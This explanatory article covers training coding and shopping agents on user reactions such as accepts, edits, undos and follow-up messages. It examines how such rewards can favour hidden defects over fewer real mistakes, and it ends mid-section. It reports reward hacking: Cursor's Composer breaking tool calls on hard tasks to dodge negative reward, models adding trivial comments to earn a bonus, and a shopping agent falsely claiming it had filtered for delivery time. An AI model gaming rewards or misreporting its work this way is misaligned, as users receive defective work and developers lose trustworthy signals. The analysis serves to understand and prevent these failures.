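# Training AI agents on user corrections, and the risk that they learn to hide mistakes

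## What are user correction signals, and what does it mean to train on them?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a website's code. Users watch it work or inspect the result later. They keep, rewrite, or discard parts of the work, and sometimes stop the agent partway. The software around the agent can record these reactions. A user correction signal is a recorded reaction that shows whether the user wanted the agent's work. Training on these signals means adjusting the model to make it more likely to produce the kind of work users kept and less likely to produce the kind they corrected.

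### One session and the records it leaves

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a password reset to an online shop. The agent writes a function that emails customers a reset link. The programmer clicks the link, sees that it works, and accepts the change. Next, the agent drafts the email, and the programmer changes "24 hours" to "one hour". The agent then renames a dozen functions in the login code to match the new ones. The programmer didn't ask for the renaming and undoes it. Finally, the agent starts a command that alters the customer database, and the programmer presses the stop key before it finishes.

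| Reaction | What the log holds | When it arrives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (reset function) | The change, the state of the code at that moment, the click | Seconds or minutes after the proposal | Whether the user read the code or only tried the link |
| Edit (email text) | Both versions and the difference between them | Minutes later, sometimes days | Whether the first version was wrong or just not to the user's taste |
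| Undo (renamed functions) | The change, then its reversal | Minutes later, sometimes days | Whether the work was bad or merely unrequested |
| Interruption (database command) | Every step up to the stop | During the work | Whether the agent had erred, was about to, or the user preferred to take over |

The remaining two signals are rejections and complaints. A rejection is a refusal before a change takes effect, as when a user dismisses a suggested line or denies the agent permission to run a command. A complaint is a message such as "that broke the checkout page". It usually comes with the user's next instruction and carries more information than a keypress, though a user who describes a symptom may not know its cause. Such feedback is common in *SWE-chat* (2026), SALT-NLP's collection of coding sessions from public software projects, where 45.7% of the analysed user turns with Claude Code,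 Anthropic's coding agent, contain a correction, a rejection or a report of failure.

In this example, the reset link also keeps working after its first use, so anyone who finds an old email can take over the account. This is a silent defect, a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure. The log records the reset link as the session's only clean success, even though the renaming may have been flawless.

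Companies that train coding models know that a user's acceptance of a suggestion is weak evidence that it was good, and some also check what happens to the accepted code. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft count how many accepted characters the user has not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. They also distinguish dismissed suggestions from ignored ones, which the user neither accepted nor dismissed. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company behind Copilot, had already moved away from relying on acceptance alone. In *The road to better completions*, it explains that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. Retention is a better measure, but a five-minute window only catches code that users revert soon after accepting it, so it would not catch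 the reset link.

Interruptions are the hardest of these signals to interpret. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks alongside an agent and asked them why they had stepped in. Often the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. But participants also stepped in when the agent's choice made them realise they had left a preference unstated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Others took over on pages that the agent handled badly, or stopped it to prevent a mistake.

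### How these signals differ from ratings and tests

Most user correction signals are implicit feedback, meaning that the developer infers quality from what users do instead of asking them for a rating. In the older and better-known method, developers pay annotators to compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Annotators look for faults because that is their job, whereas the programmer in the session was trying to finish a password reset and looked at the code only as closely as that required.

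Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fall in between. They come from real users, but only the few who give them, and they express a judgement directly, whereas an undo only implies one.

Automatic tests don't need a person to score each answer. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer writes a grader, a program that scores answers, and the platform samples several answers to each request and runs the grader on them. If the answer is code, the grader can run it. A test that clicked the reset link twice would have found the defect the programmer missed, if somebody had thought to write that test. But no test would have revealed that this shop wanted links to expire after an hour. GitHub similarly reports that the results of its own test-based evaluations do not always match what programmers prefer.

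### Reinforcement learning, told through the session

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number for what it did, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. When the agent reached the login code, the policy might have assigned a probability of 0.6 to leaving it alone, 0.3 to renaming the functions and 0.1 to asking the user first. The agent chose at random according to these probabilities and renamed the functions.

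The reward is the number that the developer, not the user, assigns to an action or a piece of work based on the user's response. A crude scheme could give +1 for an acceptance, −1 for an undo or an interruption, and a value in between for an edit, depending on how much of the original survives.

Then comes the update, which changes the model's weights, the many internal numbers that determine its probabilities. A common family of methods, the policy gradient, rests on this equation:

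∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ is the weights, J the average reward, π the policy, s the situation, a the action and R the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable. The reward scales that movement, and a negative reward reverses it. After the undo, the probability of the renaming might drop from 0.3 to 0.29 in situations like this one, with the difference going to the alternatives. A single session has little effect, and the method works by averaging over many.

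The E in the equation is an average over actions that the current policy produces. Data from the same version of the model that the developer is updating is called on-policy data. After an update, the existing data is no longer on-policy because it came from the previous version. To collect new data, the developer has to release the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and watch how they react to it. For this reason, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes releasing new versions of the completion model in Cursor, an AI code editor, many times more often than the industry norm of once every few months.

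Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer meant to encourage. GitHub saw a mild case when an early version of its completion model drifted towards longer suggestions padded with needless comments.

### Why developers want the signals

User correction signals are plentiful. Cursor's completion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users can accept or reject every suggestion it shows. Paid annotation cannot approach that volume, especially for code. In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, which describes work at the coding-assistant company Augment, Dong (2024) estimates that a human tutor might need a whole day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label one example. A conventional reward model needs at least tens of thousands of comparisons. Showing users two answers side by side, as some chatbots do, would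 avoid the cost of paid annotation, but Dong considers it too disruptive for people who are writing code.

The signals also come from real work, and this may matter more than the saving. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of Cursor's coding agent, that the computer in such a simulation is much easier to reproduce than the person using it. Finished code is a poor substitute for watching people write it. When GitHub built a model to predict a programmer's next edit, it first trained on pull requests, which are completed changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to change unfinished code and often made no edit at all. Pull requests omit abandoned attempts and half-written lines, and they contain almost no cases in which the right move is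 to leave the code alone. GitHub started again with recordings of volunteers working in their editors.

Companies report that this kind of data helps. Dong says that training on it improved Augment's model about as much as doubling the model's size would have, based on an internal benchmark. GitHub says that training on the interactions of Microsoft employees brought meaningful improvements, such as a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages. However, acceptance rate measures the same kind of user reaction that the model was trained on. The increase is good evidence that users kept more of Copilot's suggestions, but it doesn't show how many defects those suggestions contained.

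### Who trains on them, and what users may refuse

Under its current policy, which took effect on 24 April 2026, GitHub may train on interaction data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. This data includes outputs that the user accepted or modified, which is close to a definition of user correction signals. It also includes prompts, surrounding code, navigation patterns and thumbs ratings. Business and Enterprise customers' data is not used for training under this policy. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that the company stops collecting data for training once a user opts out, and that affiliates such as Microsoft must also follow that choice. GitHub does not train on private code in storage, but code that Copilot processes while someone works in a private project counts as interaction data.

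Cursor does not train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on prompts, code and "editor actions", a phrase broad enough to cover every reaction in the table above.

Anthropic lets consumer users choose whether it can train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, and they can change the setting at any time. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they do not. Anthropic's *Data usage*, the policy page for Claude Code, says the company does not train on commercial customers' data unless they opt in. Explicit feedback has separate rules. When a user presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and its *Is my data used for model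 training?* lists training among the possible uses. The short satisfaction survey in Claude Code records only a rating, which the company says it cannot use for training.

GitHub and Anthropic both exclude business customers' data from training by default, so the reactions they can learn from come largely from individual accounts. Those users may well check an agent's work differently from a company with a formal review process.

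Permission to train on a session also doesn't mean that each user reaction in it becomes a reward. Cursor says it observes how users respond to its agent, Composer, and converts those responses into reward signals. Microsoft uses reactions to Copilot's inline suggestions less directly. Gong and colleagues compute the reward from fixed rules and a second language model's assessment, and they used recorded acceptances and dismissals to calibrate that second model. Anthropic's terms permit training on coding sessions but don't specify whether an undo or an interruption ever becomes a reward.

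### Fewer mistakes, or fewer noticed mistakes

Whichever method a developer uses, the outward sign of success tends to be that users correct the agent less often. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 tasks wrong (its error rate), and its users recognise and correct half of those (their noticing rate). Leaving aside sound work that users correct anyway, the correction rate is 10 in 100. After a round of training, it falls to 5 in 100.

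The agent may now get only 10 tasks wrong, with users still catching half, so uncaught mistakes have fallen from 10 to 5. Or it may still get 20 wrong, with users catching only a quarter because the work looks more finished or the faults lie where nobody checks. Uncaught mistakes have then risen from 10 to 15. Users correct 5 tasks in 100 in both cases, so a reward based on the number of corrections would be the same for both agents. The question is which agent this kind of training tends to produce.

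## How are acceptances, rejections and edits turned into rewards?

Which of those two agents a developer gets depends partly on the reward assigned to each user reaction. Cursor has published the clearest worked example. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The existing code often doesn't reveal enough about the programmer's intent to predict that edit, so the model must also learn when to suggest nothing.

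### Cursor's reward and its threshold

In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model earns more on average by showing a suggestion than by showing nothing if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15.

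The same method works for any threshold t. If acceptance earns 1 − t and rejection earns −t, the average reward is p(1 − t) − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so +3 and −1 also give 25%, while +1 and −1, the crude scheme from the password-reset session, give 50%. A developer could set rewards for an undo or an interruption in the same way. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the model's option to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but the company has not published that formula.

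In this arithmetic p is the probability of a keypress. Whether the code is correct matters only so far as it changes that probability.

GitHub once applied a similar threshold outside the model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion when the score fell below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor instead trained its Tab model to avoid producing poor suggestions.

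The policy gradient does this without anyone estimating p, the probability that a user accepts the suggestion. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion once in ten showings. The one acceptance raises the probability of showing it with a weight of 0.75, and the nine rejections lower that probability with a combined weight of 2.25. Showing nothing earns 0, so it has no direct effect, but it gains some of the probability that the suggestion loses.

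The method needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so old logs soon lose their value. If an update makes the model suggest a comment instead of a certain renaming, for example, yesterday's log might hold hundreds of reactions to the renaming but none to the comment. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect reactions to it, so it can make at most 12 to 16 updates a day.

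### What Cursor's result measures

The trained model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01 times as many suggestions as before, so the number hardly changed. Take an old accept rate of 30% for illustration. Out of 100 suggestions, users accepted 30 and passed over 70. In the same period they would now see 79, accept about 30 and pass over 49. (If the 28% means percentage points, the number of accepted suggestions rose as well. Jackson and colleagues don't specify.)

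Cutting unwanted suggestions by almost a third helps users concentrate, but it doesn't show that the suggested code improved. If the old model had simply withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its accept rate would have risen by a factor of 1/0.79, or 27%, without any change to the remaining suggestions. Better timing could therefore explain nearly all of the rise in accept rate. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long users kept the accepted code or how many defects it contained.

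Experiments at JetBrains, a maker of code editors, show that the accept rate can rise while users write less of their code with the tool. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that the company added around its completion model. One classifier hid unpromising suggestions, which raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that users wrote with completions fell by 10% to 14%, but the groups had at most 151 users each and the fall was not statistically significant. A second classifier, which decided whether to generate a suggestion at all, was tested on about 1,750 users per group. It raised the accept rate by 2.7% and lowered the share of code written with completions by 2.4%, and both changes were significant.

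Microsoft found a similar split when it replaced two Copilot models with one. Gong and colleagues report in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* that the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The team then changed how the editor displayed suggestions. One change, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, cut dismissals by 22% with the same model. A developer who saw only the drop in dismissals might have thought the model had improved.

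### What counts as a rejection

Users accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, but they usually reject one just by doing something else, so developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, and Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The team modified Continue to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes another edit.

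Under this rule, a long suggestion that a programmer spends twelve seconds reading already counts as rejected, while one accepted at a glance earns the full reward. The cutoff therefore favors code that looks right immediately, even if nobody on the team intended it.

To train its classifiers, JetBrains treats a suggestion as a failure if the user ignores or explicitly rejects it. To measure annoyance, it counts only explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor away, because a user who keeps typing may not have minded the suggestion. JetBrains also has to switch off its existing classifiers to gather unbiased training data, because users can't react to suggestions the classifiers hide.

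How ignored suggestions are scored can change what a model learns to do. Suppose that users accept 30 of 100 suggestions, dismiss 10 and ignore 60. With Cursor's example numbers, and ignored suggestions counted as rejections, the total reward is 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5. If ignored suggestions score 0 instead, the total is 20. This second scheme also lowers the threshold for showing a suggestion, because the expected reward is positive whenever acceptance is more than a third as likely as an explicit dismissal. Since users seldom dismiss suggestions, the second scheme would reward a model for interrupting them constantly.

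Each request yields only one suggestion and one user reaction. Popular training methods sample several answers to the same request and reward those that score above the group's average. RLinf could not use such a method on live feedback, so it used a variant that learns from single reactions. The variant caps the size of each update because single reactions make the estimates noisy.

Microsoft gets round the limit by using a language model as a grader. For each recorded editing situation, the completion model produces eight candidate edits, which the grader scores from 0 to 1. In most cases a score of at least 0.8 becomes a reward of 1 and anything lower becomes 0. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent compared the grader's verdicts with what users had done and rewrote the grader's instructions to bring the two closer. This reduced wrongly failed edits by 8.4% and wrongly passed ones by 1.1%. A grader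 can apply standards that a hurried user wouldn't, but the team tuned this one to agree more closely with such users.

RLinf's results also rely on a substitute for user feedback. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had a language model score completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score on test problems from 4.5 to 6.9, compared with 6.5 for a model about twenty times its size. This shows that the training software works and can raise a judge's score, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the reward comes from people pressing Tab to accept completions.

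### Acceptance as a stand-in for time saved

Jackson and colleagues use 25% as an illustration and don't argue for it. Two years earlier, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, had worked out where such a threshold should lie if the purpose is to save programmers time. Let W be the time it takes to write the code by hand, V the time it takes to check a suggestion, E the time it takes to fix an accepted one, and L the wait for the suggestion to appear. Assuming that writing takes equally long after a rejection as it would have without the suggestion, showing it saves time when

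V + L + pE + (1 − p)W < W

which rearranges to p > (V + L) / (W − E). If the code takes 20 seconds to write, 3 to check and 4 to fix, and the wait is 1 second, the threshold is 4/16, or 25%. If checking takes 11 seconds, it rises to 75%. The right threshold therefore differs from one suggestion to the next, whereas a fixed pair of rewards imposes the same one everywhere. The formula also has no term for a silent defect that costs somebody a day's work next month.

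Mozannar and colleagues could not put this into practice because they had no good way to estimate the times. Their best predictor of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation. They predicted acceptance instead, and tested how many suggestions a filter could have hidden, using two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. The records covered about 169,000 displayed suggestions. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25% of them, and users had rejected 95% of the hidden ones. Because programmers accepted fewer than a quarter of all suggestions, the remaining 5% of the hidden ones made up about 6% of the suggestions they accepted.

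A smaller experiment by the same team suggests why acceptance is hard to predict. In it, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from twelve states such as thinking about new code or looking up documentation. A model given only the editor's records predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy, and adding the programmer's state raised this to 83.6%. Someone looking for ideas may accept a suggestion that someone in mid-thought would reject. Cursor's reward assigns the full −0.25 to the rejected suggestion, although the editor's log does not record why it was rejected. Averaging over millions of reactions removes much of this noise, unless certain kinds of suggestion tend to appear at bad moments.

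*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, subtracts the time users spend reading suggestions from the reward. The unit is the time it takes to type one character. An accepted suggestion of n characters earns n minus the reading time, and an ignored one loses the reading time. By default, the reading time is 0.077 per character plus 0.115 for moving the eyes, so a suggestion is worth showing when the probability that the user accepts it is above 0.077 + 0.115/n. That is about 13% for two characters and 9% for ten. Longer suggestions need less certainty because they save more typing for the same eye movement.

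In simulations with a user who accepted every correct suggestion and never mistyped, Chitnis and colleagues found no evidence that reinforcement learning with the more elaborate reward improved speed over a fixed threshold. They also timed nine real people and found that glancing at a wrong suggestion took about 50 milliseconds, whatever its length. That is plausible for a single word, but far too short a time to check code.

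### When acceptance decides which suggestion to show

Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which of several suggestions to show, not just whether to show a given one. This is closer to what training does. They expected it to favour short suggestions. If each line of a three-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, the whole suggestion has a 73% chance. Offering one line at a time therefore gets more acceptances, even though the user ends up with the same code and two extra interruptions.

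To test this, they trained a model to predict acceptance using only the surrounding code and the suggestion. They then took 164 Python exercises with known solutions and cut each solution off after every token (a word or fragment of a word). The acceptance model ranked the resulting candidates, which ranged from a single token to the complete answer and were all correct as far as they went.

When the prompt contained only the description of the exercise, the highest-scoring fragment could fall anywhere in the solution. When the prompt also included one or more lines of the solution, that fragment lay within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 of the 164 exercises. In at least 40, it was a single token. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the model was trained only on reactions to Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. No programmers judged the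 fragments, so the experiment shows a flaw in a learned reward but not how real users would have reacted. It is still a clear example of a reward for acceptance giving a higher score to the less useful of two correct answers.

Microsoft may have had the same problem in its product. Before the team trained its newer model specifically for completion, users kept 19% fewer characters with it than with the old pair of models. Gong and colleagues suspected that users were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting them because they were incomplete. The team added another grader that gives a reward of 0 to incomplete code, such as a function's first line without its body or a test that checks nothing.

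A bonus meant to correct one bias can create another. The same team wanted the model to propose several related edits at once, so it tried adding 0.1 to the reward for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, if the grader rated them highly enough. The models learned to add trivial comments as extra edits. In an offline evaluation based on users' recorded choices, the typical model trained with the bonus had an acceptance rate of 30.7%, compared with 34.4% without it. The comparison covered only nine models of each kind, which also differed in other ways, but the team dropped the bonus.

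### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than an acceptance or rejection because it includes the user's own version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows three ways a developer can use it. The developer can train the model to be more likely to write the edited text. The original and edited versions can form a preference pair, as if an annotator had picked the edited one. Or the amount of editing can serve as a negative reward, so that more editing means a lower reward.

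The usual measure of how much the user changed is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. When the programmer in the password-reset session changed "24 hours" to "one hour", the distance was two words, or 0.04 per word in a 50-word email. Edit distance measures the user's effort regardless of its purpose, so rewriting the greeting in a friendlier tone might give a distance five times as large, even though a wrong expiry time matters more to the shop's security.

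The preference method, called direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights to increase

log σ( β [ log π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x) − log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] )

where x is the request, y the agent's text, y′ the user's edited version, π the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the original. In effect, the policy becomes more likely to write y′ and less likely to write y than it was at the start.

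Copying the edited text works well if users fix everything, but if a user fixes only two of four faults, the training target still contains the other two. The preference method requires only that the edit improved the text. Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users, played by a language model with hidden style preferences such as "bullet points, brief". A thorough user enforced every preference in each edit, and a partial user enforced only some. The figures below show how much a thorough user then edited new work, on average, as a proportion of the text's length.

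| How the model learned | Summaries, thorough user's edits | Summaries, partial user's edits | Emails, thorough user's edits | Emails, partial user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

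For summaries, training the model to copy the edited text nearly halved the editing when the training data came from a user who edited thoroughly, but barely helped when it came from one who edited only partially. Preference training made summaries worse in one case, and the team noticed that it tended to make the models' output repetitive. Combining the two methods usually helped. The team did not run the third method, reinforcement learning on the edit cost, because it was hard to implement. The paper therefore offers only theory for the method that comes closest to directly rewarding fewer corrections.

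Misra and colleagues prove that their methods approach the best policy, given enough data and certain assumptions about users. But they define the best policy as the one whose work users edit least, with a penalty for straying from the original model, so its work may still contain defects that users overlook. None of the three signals corrects such defects. When users leave a defective text unedited, it has a cost of 0, serves as its own target, and yields no preference pair in which the defective version loses.

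An agent can also learn from edits without any change to its weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model read each edit and describe a preference that would explain it, such as "concise, with bullet points". For each new request, the system summarized the preferences from the most similar past requests and added the summary to the agent's instructions. Across 200 documents, this cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. The user can read and correct the inferred preferences, which nobody can do with a change spread across billions of weights.

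GPT-4 also played the user in those trials, although Gao and colleagues added a small check with people. Three participants edited a mixed batch of 20 texts and left 60% of the system's texts unchanged, compared with 77% of the texts by an agent that had been told the true preference. In both lines of work, the users edit for style, and the simulated users compare every text with a written list of requirements, so their noticing rate is close to 1. Fewer edits do mean better work when users notice nearly everything, so the experiments cannot show what happens when users miss things.

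### Learning from the user's next message

People who work with an agent through conversation often respond to bad work by describing what was wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts two signals from users' replies, one of which is a reward. A judge model reads the agent's action and whatever came next, then judges several times whether the action succeeded, voting +1, −1 or 0 each time. The majority vote becomes the reward. For example, "Thanks, looks good" gives +1, and a repeated request gives −1.

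The second signal uses the content of the message. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses this into a hint and adds it to the original request. Given this hint, the same agent model assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the reply it had written. Tokens that start the change without first checking the file become less likely. The model is then trained to produce probabilities closer to these when it doesn't have the hint. A reward gives one number for a whole reply, whereas this method shows which parts to change. However, it works only when the message contains a usable correction.

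Wang and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who share the agent. They counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's preferences three times in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with the reward alone and 29.7 with the hints alone. When the agent learned from each user separately, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 for software that stores notes about the user without changing the model.

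The student in this experiment wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, which meant no bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant considered feedback detailed enough once it reached 100 tokens. The teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The tasks were school mathematics problems, but the measure of success did not include whether the mathematics was right. The experiment shows that an agent can quickly learn the surface features that stop a user from complaining.

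*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a study from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. It trained a model in two stages on logs of real customers using the company's shopping assistant. The first stage used sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products, and its reward depended on where it placed the one the customer had bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and so on down to 0 if the product was missing. The reward does not account for later returns.

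The second stage used customers' next messages, with hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does. A language model sorted the messages by type and discarded those in which the customer changed the subject or gave up, on the grounds that these carry little information about the recommendation. Only 8% of the 8,249 examples it kept were explicit criticism. In about two thirds, the customer added a requirement that the agent could have inferred, and most of the rest were plain refusals.

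After both stages, the model ranked the purchased product first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. Nearly all of that gain came from the purchase stage. The share of replies that another language model judged to have resolved the customer's problem rose from about 55% to 60%, mostly because of the messages. No customers saw these replies, so this measure is weaker than the first, which compares the ranking with what a customer bought.

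One published example shows that a judged improvement may not be real. A customer asked for outfits that would arrive the same day. The original agent promised same-day delivery but listed sets marked for next-day arrival, so the contradiction was visible. The trained model replied that it had filtered for the deadline and that its choices supported 30-minute express delivery. The judge marked the problem as resolved, although two of the three recommendations were from brands whose sets the original reply had marked for next-day arrival, and the abridged example gives no delivery dates for the new sets.

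## What happened when a coding agent was trained on live user reactions?

Most experiments on learning from edits and messages used simulated users or old logs. In March 2026, Cursor described training its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of people who were using it for their work. Composer reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project, so its users have far more to check than someone looking at a one-line completion. (The company has since changed hands. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and by the end of November its product had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

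### The five-hour loop

In each cycle, Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, drawing on billions of tokens from their sessions. The company converts these responses into rewards, uses them to update the model's weights, and runs automatic evaluations on the updated model. If the scores don't drop significantly, it releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again. Jackson and colleagues say the whole process takes about five hours, which leaves time for four releases a day.

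The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Old reactions could push a change too far, for example by making Composer shorten explanations it has already shortened. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid old reactions. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor hasn't published which reactions count or how much each is worth. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on the later Composer 2, says only that the team looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. Cassano also explains that live training can't build an agent from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and it would get no feedback. Composer therefore first learns to reason and use its tools in simulated sessions, where Cursor can also compare 16 or even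 128 attempts at the same task.

The evaluations before each release are the only step that doesn't depend on user reactions. They include CursorBench, a private set of tasks that the company took from its own engineers' sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the typical request is 390 characters and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code. An update that pleased users but made Composer worse at these tasks could fail the evaluations. But faults that the evaluations can't detect could still reach users, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the scores of the checkpoints that passed.

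### What improved

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response (latency) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

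The first two results measure what users did, not how many defects the code contained. If Composer's error rate started at 20% and users noticed 50% of the errors, a relative fall of 3.13% in complaints could mean that the error rate dropped to 19.4% or that users noticed only 48.4% of the errors.

Cursor doesn't state how long an edit must last to count as persistent, and the reset link that works twice could stay in the code for years. One commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that people also accept code because fixing it would be more work. Another wanted to know whether the code had survived review, whether it was still running two months later, and how many incidents it had caused. Those records would come much closer to counting defects, but they would arrive long after the five-hour cycle had ended.

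Latency doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. An agent can become faster by wasting fewer steps, but also by checking less of its own work.

### Broken tool calls

An agent reads a file or runs a command by writing a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

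This may seem odd, since a discarded example teaches the model nothing. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but they don't explain how training produced the habit. The most likely explanation, inferred from how policy gradients work, doesn't require Composer to have had a plan. When training punishes valid attempts at a hard task, those attempts become less likely, and options that are never punished, such as broken calls, become more likely.

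Suppose the agent has just two options, a valid attempt and a broken call. Let q be the probability of the broken call, A the average reward for a valid attempt and B the reward for a broken call. In the simplest form of the policy gradient, the average update pushes q up or down in proportion to

q(1 − q)(B − A)

Discarding the broken calls has the same effect as setting B to 0. It lets the agent avoid a penalty by making a broken call, much as the Tab model can by suggesting nothing, though Cursor did not intend to give the agent this option.

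If a satisfied user is worth +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, then A is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on a hard task that succeeds 20% of the time. B − A is then 0.6, so broken calls become more common. On an easy task that succeeds 90% of the time, A is 0.8 and B − A is −0.8, so broken calls become rarer. The resulting agent breaks its calls on hard tasks and gets them right on easy ones.

The training data would make this look like progress. Take 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and assume that a broken call removes the whole task from the data:

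| | Valid attempts at every task | Broken calls on all the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that satisfy the user | 76 | 72 |
| Tasks left in the training data | 100 | 80 |
| Average reward in the data | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises by more than half while four more users go without what they asked for.

Many training methods make the problem worse by subtracting the average reward from each reward, so that only above-average work becomes more likely. A discarded example then counts as average work. With an average reward of 0.52, the agent does better by breaking the call on any task where its chance of success is below 76%. Without the subtraction, that threshold is 50%.

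Some developers discard simulated attempts that exceed the maximum length, which can have a similar effect. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites work by Du and colleagues in which this made the model's output grow too quickly. Cursor's team saw no benefit from the practice in small trials and kept the overlong attempts in the data.

Cursor fixed this problem by including the broken calls as negative examples. If B is −1, then B − A on the hard task is −0.4, and the broken calls disappear. A valid attempt can't average less than −1, so it always scores at least as well as a broken call. A single broken call is harder to penalize in a long session. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor gives the example of a call to a tool that doesn't exist, which barely changes the session's reward when it is one error among hundreds of calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at the point of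 the error.

### Questions in place of edits

In the second failure, Composer started asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which is closer to something users might want. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

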